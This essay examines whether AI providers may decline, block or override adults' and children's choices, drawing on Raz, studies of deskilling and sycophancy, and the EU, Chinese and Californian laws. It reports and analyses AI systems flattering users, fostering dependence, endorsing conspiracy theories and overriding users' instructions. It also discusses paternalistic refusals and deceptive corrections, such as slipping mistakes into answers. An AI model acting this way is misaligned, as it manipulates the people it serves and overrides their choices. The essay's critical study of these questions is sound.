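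Raz's account of authority gives one way to approach the question. In the abstract of *The Problem of Authority*, he describes his problem as the possible justification of "subjecting one's will to that of another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his answer, which has two conditions:

1. The person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons himself.
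2. The matter is not one where it is more important that he decide for himself than that he decide well.

When both conditions hold, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. A diver who accepts her guide's order to surface goes up without treating the order as one more consideration to weigh, because she is more likely to do the right thing that way.

The second condition, which Raz calls the independence condition, rules out some very competent authorities. In the encyclopedia's example, a team of government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friends than he would find on his own. It might still be better for Alf to choose his own friends, even if he sometimes chooses badly.

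An AI system could pass both parts of this test on some subjects. Suppose it is much better than Paul at filling in tax returns. He would better meet his duty to pay the right amount by following its instructions, and it matters little whether he works out the figures himself. But this doesn't show that the provider may force him to file, because Raz's test concerns the power to give people duties, which the encyclopedia distinguishes from being justified in enforcing directives by coercion.

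Stephen Darwall objects to Raz that a client might do better by following her financial adviser's instructions than by investing on her own, yet she isn't accountable to the adviser for ignoring them, and the adviser can't demand that she obey. Raz can reply that a duty to follow a directive doesn't give the person who issued it a right to obedience. He might also deny that the adviser passes his test for legitimate authority, since people are free not to pursue more money. The adviser may not take over the client's account on either reply.

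The test is much harder to pass for Paul's ten years. Raz thinks the reasons that apply to people go beyond their present wishes, so if the game really is worthless, Paul may be ignoring good reasons to keep working, and the system may be right. But he has little evidence that it judges such matters better than he does. He can check its tax calculations within a year, but he would need ten years to assess a decision about how to spend a decade, and he would never see how the other decade would have gone. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reads Raz as requiring that people be able to judge an authority's record, even if they can't follow its reasoning, and warns that they may be unable to judge the record of an AI system far more capable than they are.

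The paper also cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more automatically gives someone legitimate authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), an article about AI and lawmaking, draws a related distinction between theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, and practical authorities, which give them reasons to act. If the system is good at predicting how people's lives turn out, Paul should take its prediction about his job prospects seriously, but he can still decide to play.

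The independence condition would probably exclude the system's guidance even if that guidance were excellent. Deciding how to spend one's thirties seems more like choosing friends than like filling in a tax return. Raz doesn't say exactly how to weigh deciding well against deciding for oneself, and the answer might be different for someone about to suffer brain damage because of a fear of needles. But Paul knows what he is giving up, and the decision shapes most of his life for ten years.

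Some philosophers think Raz's conditions for authority are too weak. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he will do it worse than anyone else. George acts better on his own reasons by following Nazi orders, yet it would be perverse to say the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing people.

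Paul may have no way to tell whether the provider is trustworthy. It might want him to have good options at forty, or it might earn more from customers who have jobs. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people sometimes have good grounds to trust a decision they can't understand, but that these grounds often depend on outside verification and shared interests, which are frequently both missing when organisations exercise power through computers.

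### A provider compared with a state

A state would not necessarily do better than the provider on Raz's test. Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim, because the test has to be applied person by person and subject by subject. The independence condition would also count against a ministry that ordered Paul back to work.

The state's advantage is the public commitment to everyone's autonomy that lets Raz's ideal state coerce people without insulting them. Paul can read a law, challenge it in court and vote against the people who passed it, but he may not know that the provider has a rule about electricians' licences. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes how private companies set rules about speech and access for enormous numbers of people, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. It adds that a decision nobody can explain looks arbitrary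 even when it is correct.

A provider could improve on this by publishing its rules, giving reasons and letting users appeal to a human being. These would be real protections, and some states offer weaker ones, but they would not explain why the provider should make rules about Paul's life at all. *Lecture I* (2024) similarly asks on what basis the companies that build the most powerful AI systems could consider themselves democratically authorised. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first condition fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If that is right, an elected legislature may have a claim on Paul that no company could acquire just by giving better guidance.

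A provider can sometimes act on the state's authority. A bank that freezes an account under a court order is coercing the customer, but the court has made the decision and the customer can contest it there. If a legislature passed a justified law requiring AI agents to block certain payments, a provider that enforced it would be in a similar position. It would not be entitled to add restrictions of its own.

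The opposing case is that none of this is needed, because a provider is a private business, not a government. It chooses what to sell, nobody has to buy it, and anyone who dislikes its rules can go elsewhere. Competition gives this argument some support. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) starts from the fact that models refuse different requests and that refusals can affect which model people use. If one system won't sell Paul's tools, he can find another that will.

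This seems right about most refusals. Requiring a provider to help with every lawful request would also restrict the people who run it, who may not want to take part in something they think foolish. Jonathan Parry's account of paternalism suggests one qualification. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he thinks competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their property. A provider can refuse because it wants no part in Paul's plan, without relying on his good. But if it refuses in order to improve his life, he may have a complaint even though it hasn't coerced him.

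The right to leave is a weaker defence of withdrawals and lockouts. The provider might say that Paul accepted its rules by continuing to use the service. A. John Simmons, writing about citizens and states, thinks silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does, it is clear how to object, and the consequences of objecting are not too harsh. David Hume compared citizens who can't afford to emigrate with a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule merely by not jumping into the sea. Paul chose his provider, so he is much freer than Hume's passenger, but Leila is closer to the passenger because she would lose access to her money if she left.

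Consent can be valid even when refusing would have serious consequences. People are bound by insurance contracts they sign because going without cover would be terrible. But insurers don't usually cause the illnesses they cover. If the provider has made it hard for Paul to leave by keeping his records, it can't treat his staying as consent.

Being able to leave protects users even less against overriding and deception. Paul discovers that the system has renewed his licence only after it has spent his money, and if it has steered him skilfully, he may never find out. Agreeing to let an agent pay his bills does not mean agreeing to let it make payments he has forbidden. He could have given that permission, as Priya did when she asked the casino to turn her away, but only knowingly.

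Competition also protects users only if the competitors behave differently. *Blind Refusal*, an article in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter about models that won't help people get around even unjust rules, observes that such refusals matter more as people get more of their information through AI. If every provider refused to help Paul advertise his tools, he could still put a card in a shop window. But if every bank required customers to use an agent, and every agent refused to release money for the game, he would have no alternative. Together, the providers would control his choice about as effectively as a law, even though no single provider had forced him to do anything.

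## Evidence that using AI reduces people's later autonomy

A provider that blocks a user's choice to protect their later autonomy has to believe that the choice would damage it. Researchers have begun to study one such choice, relying on an AI system, and their results give some idea of how much a provider could know about the damage.

Anyone who claims that an AI assistant harmed its user in Raz's sense has to show that using it caused a lasting loss of ability, options or independence, and that the loss leaves the user with less than he is due. Suppose Omar lets an assistant write all his letters for a year, and when it stops working, his first few letters are slow and clumsy. This doesn't show that he has lost any autonomy, because he might write as well as ever after two weeks' practice, or he might have been getting worse anyway because he is ill or has less to write about. Even if the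 assistant has permanently made him a poor letter-writer, he may still be able to run his life well.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use the AI model Claude, Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues make a similar point about skills. They don't think that forgetting how to navigate by the stars makes someone with GPS any less empowered, but they would worry if she lost skills she needed to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on that judgement.

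### Abilities

The mental abilities that Raz thinks an autonomous person needs, such as planning, are much broader than the skills researchers have usually tested.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment, in which three groups of pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised mathematics problems. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the third worked alone. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes, over four ninety-minute sessions. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI,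 but then scored 17% worse on a test. Pupils with the hinting version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who practised alone.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the ordinary chatbot very probably caused the lower scores. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the same study under another title, suggests that pupils tried to use it as a crutch. They failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had, but Raz could still call this a harm, as he could with the idle teacher. The scores don't show whether it also damaged their autonomy. A girl who practised this way throughout her schooling might find many careers closed to her, but a lower score on one topic after four sessions isn't evidence that this would happen.

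Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. If they later approved of having relied on the chatbot, their approval was based partly on that mistake.

Studies of doctors come closer to showing the loss of an existing skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI software that marks suspicious areas on the camera image of a patient's bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that could become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648.

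That is a large drop, but the study was not randomised, and the review points out that a change in the patients or the season might explain it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group.

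The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The two teams counted different growths, and three of the seven inexperienced Norwegians carried out 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using the software. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a small rise. The Polish study estimated a fall of about 31% in the odds, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. So experienced doctors may lose some of this skill, or none. Even a large loss would matter mainly to their patients. A doctor who misses more growths is worse at her job, but she can still decide how to live, unless she loses her job as a result.

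There is also some evidence that AI can build skills. The inexperienced Norwegians did better while they had the software, though it isn't clear that the gain lasted once they no longer had it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI had improved the quality of their later examinations, but with so few people, ordinary differences in talent could explain the result.

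People who can do something only with AI do have the ability, though someone might object that it isn't really theirs. A short-sighted woman who needs glasses can still read, and nobody thinks the glasses make her less autonomous. The software helps the trainee in much the same way. But an ability that depends on AI is less secure, because a provider can withdraw its software or triple the price, whereas an optician can't switch off a customer's glasses from a distance.

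### Options

None of these studies measures how many valuable options people have after using AI, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly leave the narrowing of people's options to future research. The closest evidence concerns contact with friends and family, because someone who drifts away from everyone he knows loses valuable options.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Participants who talked to it for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the experiment, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning that they felt they needed it and were distressed without it.

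Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot and a type of conversation topic, but participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who became lonelier during the month for another reason, such as a break-up, may have turned to the chatbot more as a result. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

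A later experiment gives better evidence about cause. It concerned sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. Those with AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. One version agreed with them and supported their views, another set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged them.

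After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, but the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. If a slight dissatisfaction with their friends lasted for years, people might see less of them and eventually lose them, but a difference of 0.19 points is very weak evidence that this would happen.

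Research on harm will also tend to miss people whose options AI has widened. Leila's system lets her read her post and manage her own money, so a count of troubling conversations would not include her. Sharma and colleagues accept that AI will greatly empower people in many cases, but they measured only the risks. So these studies can't show whether people on the whole have gained or lost options by using AI.

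### Independence

A person can rely on someone else without losing their independence. A patient can follow her doctor's advice without being coerced or manipulated. Someone can also be emotionally dependent on a chatbot without either happening, although the dependence gives the provider power over him, as with Leila.

Sycophancy is more of a threat, because flattery can distort a person's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed actions users had taken or were considering 49% more often than people did. They also asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it in an eight-turn chat. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right, and about 10% lower on willingness to apologise or put things right, than those who talked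 to a less agreeable one. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary quarrels, and telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce the effects.

These experiments measured what people believed and intended just after one exchange, so they can't show a lasting change. In the imaginary quarrels, the comparison group read a reply that took the other side, so some of the difference may come from that criticism rather than the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing against their neutral version. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Three weeks of sycophancy had no measurable effect on people's intellectual humility either.

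A model may flatter people only because users rated flattering answers highly during its training. But Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, which gives companies little incentive to reduce the flattery. A company that knowingly keeps the flattery because it increases trust and use comes close to manipulating its users.

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use by having Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe problem, which included confirming delusions and inventing information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships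 and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

A risky conversation may do no damage, so they also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted in a way that didn't express their own values. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of such actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

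Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the AI. But the figures could also be too high. Claude sometimes misclassified conversations, and wrongly flagging one in every two thousand would be enough to produce the 0.048% figure by itself. Each conversation was also analyzed separately, so if a man cut off his brother because of something Claude told him, nobody can tell from the data whether they later reconciled.

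Users' approval is a poor guide to whether they have been harmed. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the risky ones received more approval than average, as did those in which a user had come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only where people had made judgements or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these people had expressed regret. Someone who is grateful for a delusion may complain less but have lost more autonomy than someone who regrets sending a message, since the person with regrets can still judge what they did. The risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because the models changed, people confided in them more, or different people were leaving ratings.

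### How much depends on the design

The Turkish pupils did worse after using one chatbot but not after using a revised version of it. Ibrahim's three versions were the same model with different instructions. So using AI has no single effect on people's autonomy. Results for GPT-4 in 2023 or GPT-4o a little later also may not hold for newer systems.

It is also hard to guess which designs are safe. When Fang and colleagues allowed for how long people talked, those who used a chatbot with a warm, expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, and so were those who used a neutral voice. These advantages shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that people who were already highly dependent after the first week improved more with the expressive voice than with text.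 People whom the researchers asked to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier, but also less dependent, than people who could talk about anything.

Letting users choose the design may not protect them. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to carry on with the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. However, they chose after only three short exchanges with each version, so their choice doesn't show that they would endorse the flattery after a year of it.

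### Predicting one person's loss

Averages from experiments do not show what will happen to Omar. Among the Norwegian endoscopists, for example, one experienced doctor found polyps in 36.1% of examinations before using AI and 28.5% afterwards, while another's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The first may have lost some skill and the second may have gained some, but each did so few examinations that luck or a different mix of patients could explain much of the change.

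Researchers also haven't found reliable signs of who is at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether sycophancy had more effect on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no such pattern in their main results. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, but this was an exploratory result. How lonely people were at the start strongly predicted how lonely they were at the end, but that doesn't identify the people a chatbot will make lonelier.

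Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs and actions were more common in conversations where the user seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI or unable to cope without it. Claude identified both the warning signs and the distortions from the same transcript, so the result shows only that they tend to appear together, not that the signs predict later harm. On a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", Claude's ratings were within one level of a human reader's more than 95% of the time. That is decent agreement, but a difference of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and neither Claude nor the human reader had information about what happened to the user afterwards.

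Omar's assistant would have some advantages over these researchers, especially if it remembered a year of conversations. But it would have only what he told it, and not, for example, the letter he wrote by hand to his aunt. If he wrote that he couldn't manage without it, he might be describing a serious problem or complimenting it. A sycophantic assistant would also tend to accept his account of how he was doing, which might be as optimistic as the pupils' view of their learning. And if it stopped everyone it flagged as in danger, it would have no data on which of them would have been fine otherwise. At present, neither a researcher nor the system seems able to predict from a conversation that a particular person will suffer a lasting loss of autonomy.

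Even a much better predictor would raise many false alarms, because serious losses are probably rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people use an assistant and one in a thousand of them will suffer a serious and lasting loss of autonomy. If the assistant flags 90% of these 100 people and 5% of everyone else, it will flag 90 people correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

| | Will suffer the loss | Will not suffer it | Total |
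|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The assistant flags 5,085 people, and fewer than one in fifty of them would have suffered the loss. If the provider improved it until it wrongly flagged only 1% of unaffected people, it would still raise 999 false alarms, and only about one in twelve of the people flagged would be in real danger. A false alarm does little harm if the assistant only asks the user a question, but serious harm if it locks them out of their account.

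Repeated checks increase the share of unaffected users who are wrongly flagged. Suppose the assistant checks each conversation separately and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its mistakes were independent, about 87% of unaffected users would trigger at least one false alarm over 200 conversations. The real figure would be lower, since one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, but it could still be very high.

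The provider could do much better by checking only people who were already at high risk. In a group of 10,000 where one in twenty would suffer the loss, the original assistant would correctly flag 450 people and wrongly flag 475, so about half of its flags would be correct. But the provider would first have to know which users were at high risk, and none of the studies of conversations followed people for longer than four weeks.

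## Whether an AI system may block or override a user's choice

A provider can seldom tell whether a particular user is about to lose much autonomy, but it doesn't need much evidence to give advice. It can suggest that Paul keep his licence on little more than a hunch. To stop him from giving it up, it would need good answers to six questions:

1. Is the user likely to suffer a serious loss of autonomy?
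2. Is his choice voluntary?
3. Would a milder measure work?
4. Would the block cost less autonomy than it saves?
5. Does the provider have the authority to impose it?
6. Can the user contest it?

The table shows what each view requires before a provider may block an adult's choice for his own good.

| | Raz | Sovereignty theorist | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious loss | Yes, one that leaves him with less than he is due | Matters only for how voluntary his choice must be | Any loss counts, in proportion to its size and likelihood |
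| Voluntary choice | Counts against the block, more heavily in matters he should decide for himself | Rules out the block, unless he agreed to it in advance | Matters only through its effect on autonomy |
| Milder measure | None would work | None would work | None would leave people with more autonomy |
| Cost of the block | Less than it saves, counting his lost independence | Not weighed if his choice is voluntary | Less than it saves, counting everyone affected |
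| Authority | Required | Must come from him, except in an emergency | Matters only if it improves the results |
| Chance to contest | Required | Required, so that he can show the choice is his own | Matters only if it improves the results |

A maximiser asks only whether the block leaves people with more autonomy. She would care about a provider's authority only if users resented unauthorised blocks so much that the blocks failed. Raz and the sovereignty theorist treat authority as a separate requirement. A provider that lacked it could not justify a block on the ground that it would preserve a great deal of autonomy, except perhaps in an emergency, when there is no time to find someone who has authority.

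The answers also depend on whether the provider wants to decline a user's request, block his choice or override it. Declining means not doing what he asks while leaving him free to do it some other way. Blocking means stopping him from doing it, or making it very hard. Overriding means doing something in his affairs that he has forbidden.

### Four adults

Gail is fifty-two and lives alone. She spends six hours a day talking to a companion chatbot, a system that imitates a friend or partner. She knows it is software, has kept her job, and wants no limit on how long she can use it.

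Gail's provider may make its companion unavailable to everyone after midnight, much as a swimming pool may close at nine, if it tells customers before they pay. It doesn't need a view about what is good for her to do this. But it should give her some notice before ending the companion, which has become a large part of her life, because losing it without warning could harm her on Raz's definition even if the provider had the right to end it.

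Blocking would mean, for example, locking Gail's phone against every AI companion on the market. The experiments on chatbots found only small average changes in how much people socialised, which is nowhere near enough to show that she will end up with less than she is due. The case for blocking would be stronger if the companion begged her to stay whenever she said goodnight, because the provider would then be partly responsible for her six hours of use. But stopping the begging is an obvious milder measure, and the provider can't claim that a block is necessary until it has tried that.

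The system also may not override Gail's instructions by writing to her sister to say that Gail is lonely. But if Gail said she was about to kill herself, the provider could reasonably call for help, because it would have good reason to doubt that her choice was voluntary and no time to find out.

Hamid, a nineteen-year-old university student, wants finished answers to his statistics exercises. A tutoring service can decline and give hints, since he signed up for hints. A general assistant's refusal is harder to justify if the assistant would give an accountant the same answer. Refusing doesn't coerce Hamid, but it means the assistant has decided what is good for him without being asked. It would do better to ask whether he wants the answer or the practice, and to tell him that pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot overestimated how much they had learned.

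If Hamid means to hand in the answers as his own work, he is asking the provider to help him deceive his examiners and the future employers who will rely on his degree. That gives the provider a reason to decline that is unrelated to his autonomy.

The university should decide whether to block the student from using chatbots. It can ban them all from the exam hall, because students enrol partly to be tested on what they can do by themselves, and they can appeal if it treats them unfairly. A provider that disabled other chatbots on his laptop for the sake of his education would not have that authority. It would be even worse for a system to override his choice by slipping mistakes into his answers so that he would learn not to rely on it, because that would be deceiving him, no matter how much statistics he learned.

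After a bad divorce, Irene is sick of making decisions, so she tells an AI agent to take over her savings and choose her home, doctor and holidays. She wants the arrangement to be irrevocable, even if she later begs to end it.

Irene's request resembles Daniel's contract with Mrs Ward, but here the provider can solve most of the problem by refusing to make the arrangement irrevocable. It can run her affairs for thirty years on condition that she can take them back at any time. She loses only the power to bind herself for good. Even if Cohen is right that she may give up her autonomy, no company is obliged to help her do so.

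The provider must also ensure that she can exercise her right to leave. If the agent reads her post, answers her phone and holds her passwords, she can hardly rely on it to cancel the arrangement. She needs a way to cancel that the agent does not control, such as visiting her bank.

A state might block Irene's choice by forbidding every company to accept irrevocable control of a person's life. Raz could support this ban, since she would otherwise make no more decisions about her life. A maximiser who counted only options might oppose the ban if the agent would make Irene rich and so give her more options, which is a good reason not to count only options. A strict sovereignty theorist would object to the ban but could still accept courts refusing to enforce the arrangement, as with Daniel's contract.

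Overriding Irene would mean taking control from the agent while she still wanted it to have control. If she changes her mind and asks for her savings back, a provider that returns them is only doing what she asked.

Suppose that, in addition to her casino ban, Priya tells her payment agent to refuse all gambling payments for a year unless she gives a month's notice. Three months later, she wants to place a bet without giving notice. The agent may decline to pay. If she also had it freeze her other cards, it may block her from betting with those too. Like the doorman, it doesn't have to show that the bet would harm her, because she gave it its authority.

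However, she authorised only this one restriction. The agent may not also move her wages into a pension where she can't touch them. Nor may it keep the freeze in place after the month's notice on the ground that she is still weak, although a maximiser might want it to. The casino's doorman knew which door to guard, but the agent must decide whether a raffle ticket, a poker evening or a volatile share counts as gambling. It should read her instruction narrowly and ask her about doubtful cases in advance. If the provider later adds shares to the list without asking her, the provider is imposing a restriction she did not authorise.

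### Restraining providers and restraining users

Legislators could protect Gail by forbidding her provider to make the companion beg her to stay, or by forbidding her to talk to it for more than two hours. Mill could accept the ban on begging as preventing harm to others, because it protects her from a company that is trying to sway her judgement. The two-hour limit is paternalistic because it overrules her judgement.

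Some restraints on providers are paternalistic too. Gerald Dworkin called it impure paternalism when the state restricts one group to protect another, for example by stopping companies from making cigarettes to protect smokers. An informed smoker loses his cigarettes just as he would if the state had forbidden him to smoke. This objection usually doesn't apply to a ban on manipulation, because manipulation mostly works on people who haven't noticed it and so haven't agreed to it. But if Gail knows all about the begging and has asked for it because she likes to feel missed, a ban would take away something she chose.

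The European Union's AI Act restrains providers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes that legislators made to it in July 2026. They added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, but left the ban on manipulation in Article 5 as it was. Under that ban, nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

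1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It distorts someone's behaviour, by design or in effect, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes him to take a decision he would not otherwise have taken.
4. It causes significant harm to him or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The ban does not cover all influence, however. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission doesn't regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative, as long as it avoids techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities.

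The last condition matters most for Raz. Suppose the provider buries Paul's messages about the game until he goes back to work. It has manipulated him, but if he is now richer and has better prospects, a court may find no significant harm. So this article might allow a provider to manipulate its users for their own good. A court that shared Raz's idea of harm might count Paul's lost independence as significant harm, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

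Article 5 also forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where this distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This rule could protect Leila if her provider used her blindness to keep her in a job. It is less clear whether the rule would protect someone who was merely lonely.

China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. They cover systems that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or educational tools, so they would apply to Gail's companion but not to an ordinary tutor for Hamid. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full translation into Japanese, shows that most of the rules restrain providers. A provider may not pander to users in ways that foster emotional dependence and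 damage their real relationships. It also may not manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests, or aim to replace their social contact. When a user asks to leave a conversation, the provider must end it promptly and not try to keep them talking. It must also give notice before closing a service or, if it can't give advance notice, announce the closure promptly.

The rules do not limit adults' hours of use. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind them to watch the time, and it must remind users who seem too dependent that they are talking to an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the two-hour reminder applies only to users who show signs of dependence, but the rules themselves do not restrict it to those users. Xinhua's (2026) report that platforms must "limit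 excessive use" makes the rules for adults sound stricter than they are.

The provision on emergencies is more intrusive. A provider that finds a user in a life-threatening crisis, or facing or already suffering a major loss of property, must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. The provision does not make this duty depend on whether she agrees or how voluntary her choice was. The duty is easy to defend when a user is suicidal or when a fraudster is persuading her to empty her account. But suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she is giving most of her money to a charity, and her emergency contact is a husband who bullies her. If the provider counts the gift as a major loss, it will alert her husband, the person she most needs to keep out of the decision.

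An earlier draft would also have restricted older people's choices, by forbidding providers to simulate an elderly user's relatives (Mayer Brown, 2026). That ban would have been impure paternalism. An eighty-year-old widower may fully understand that a chatbot isn't his wife and still want to hear something like her voice. The final rules drop the ban and instead require providers to guide older users and warn them of risks. This change seems right, since being old doesn't make a choice involuntary.

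Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the final rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and want regulators to consider users' mental state as well. Feinberg would also consider mental state more important than age. But providers would then have to infer users' mental state from their conversations, and there is little evidence that they can do this well.

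Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which discusses the Chinese draft, argues that, broadly, American rules leave users to decide what relationship to have with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and try to build social values into the system. California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), fits this description of American rules quite well. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, but it doesn't limit what adults may do. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives users some power over the provider.

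Legislators left out a rule that would have protected adults without paternalism. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Unpredictable rewards also help keep people playing slot machines. Under such a rule, Gail could still have talked to her companion for six hours, but the provider would have had fewer tricks to keep her talking.

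AI companies also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, and to lean towards autonomy over welfare when a legal activity endangers only the user. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance they would not endorse on reflection. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

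Both documents mostly restrain the models and leave the user free. Anthropic's appeal to what people would endorse on reflection is attractive because it judges dependence by the user's own standards and not the company's. But the model still has to guess what a user would endorse, and guessing that they would endorse more conversation will often benefit the company. Neither document protects users as a law can, since a company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes.

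### Children

A ten-year-old is still developing the abilities that Raz thinks autonomy requires, and she is owed an upbringing that lets her develop them. A provider that limits her use of a chatbot is therefore not overruling someone already competent to run her own life. Soft paternalism permits much of what adults do to protect her. Her parents and teachers also have an authority over her that no company has over Gail.

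This changes the answer to Hamid's case if the student is twelve. Her teacher may insist on a chatbot that gives only hints and block other chatbots during lessons. If the school issues one that does all her exercises, the school may be failing her much as the idle teacher failed his pupils. Nobody should override her by secretly changing her work, because that would deceive her, as it would an adult, and teach her nothing useful.

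In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for children with stricter ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) explains that legislators named the new law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes the law's main provisions, most of which take effect in July 2027. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, praising children excessively, or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

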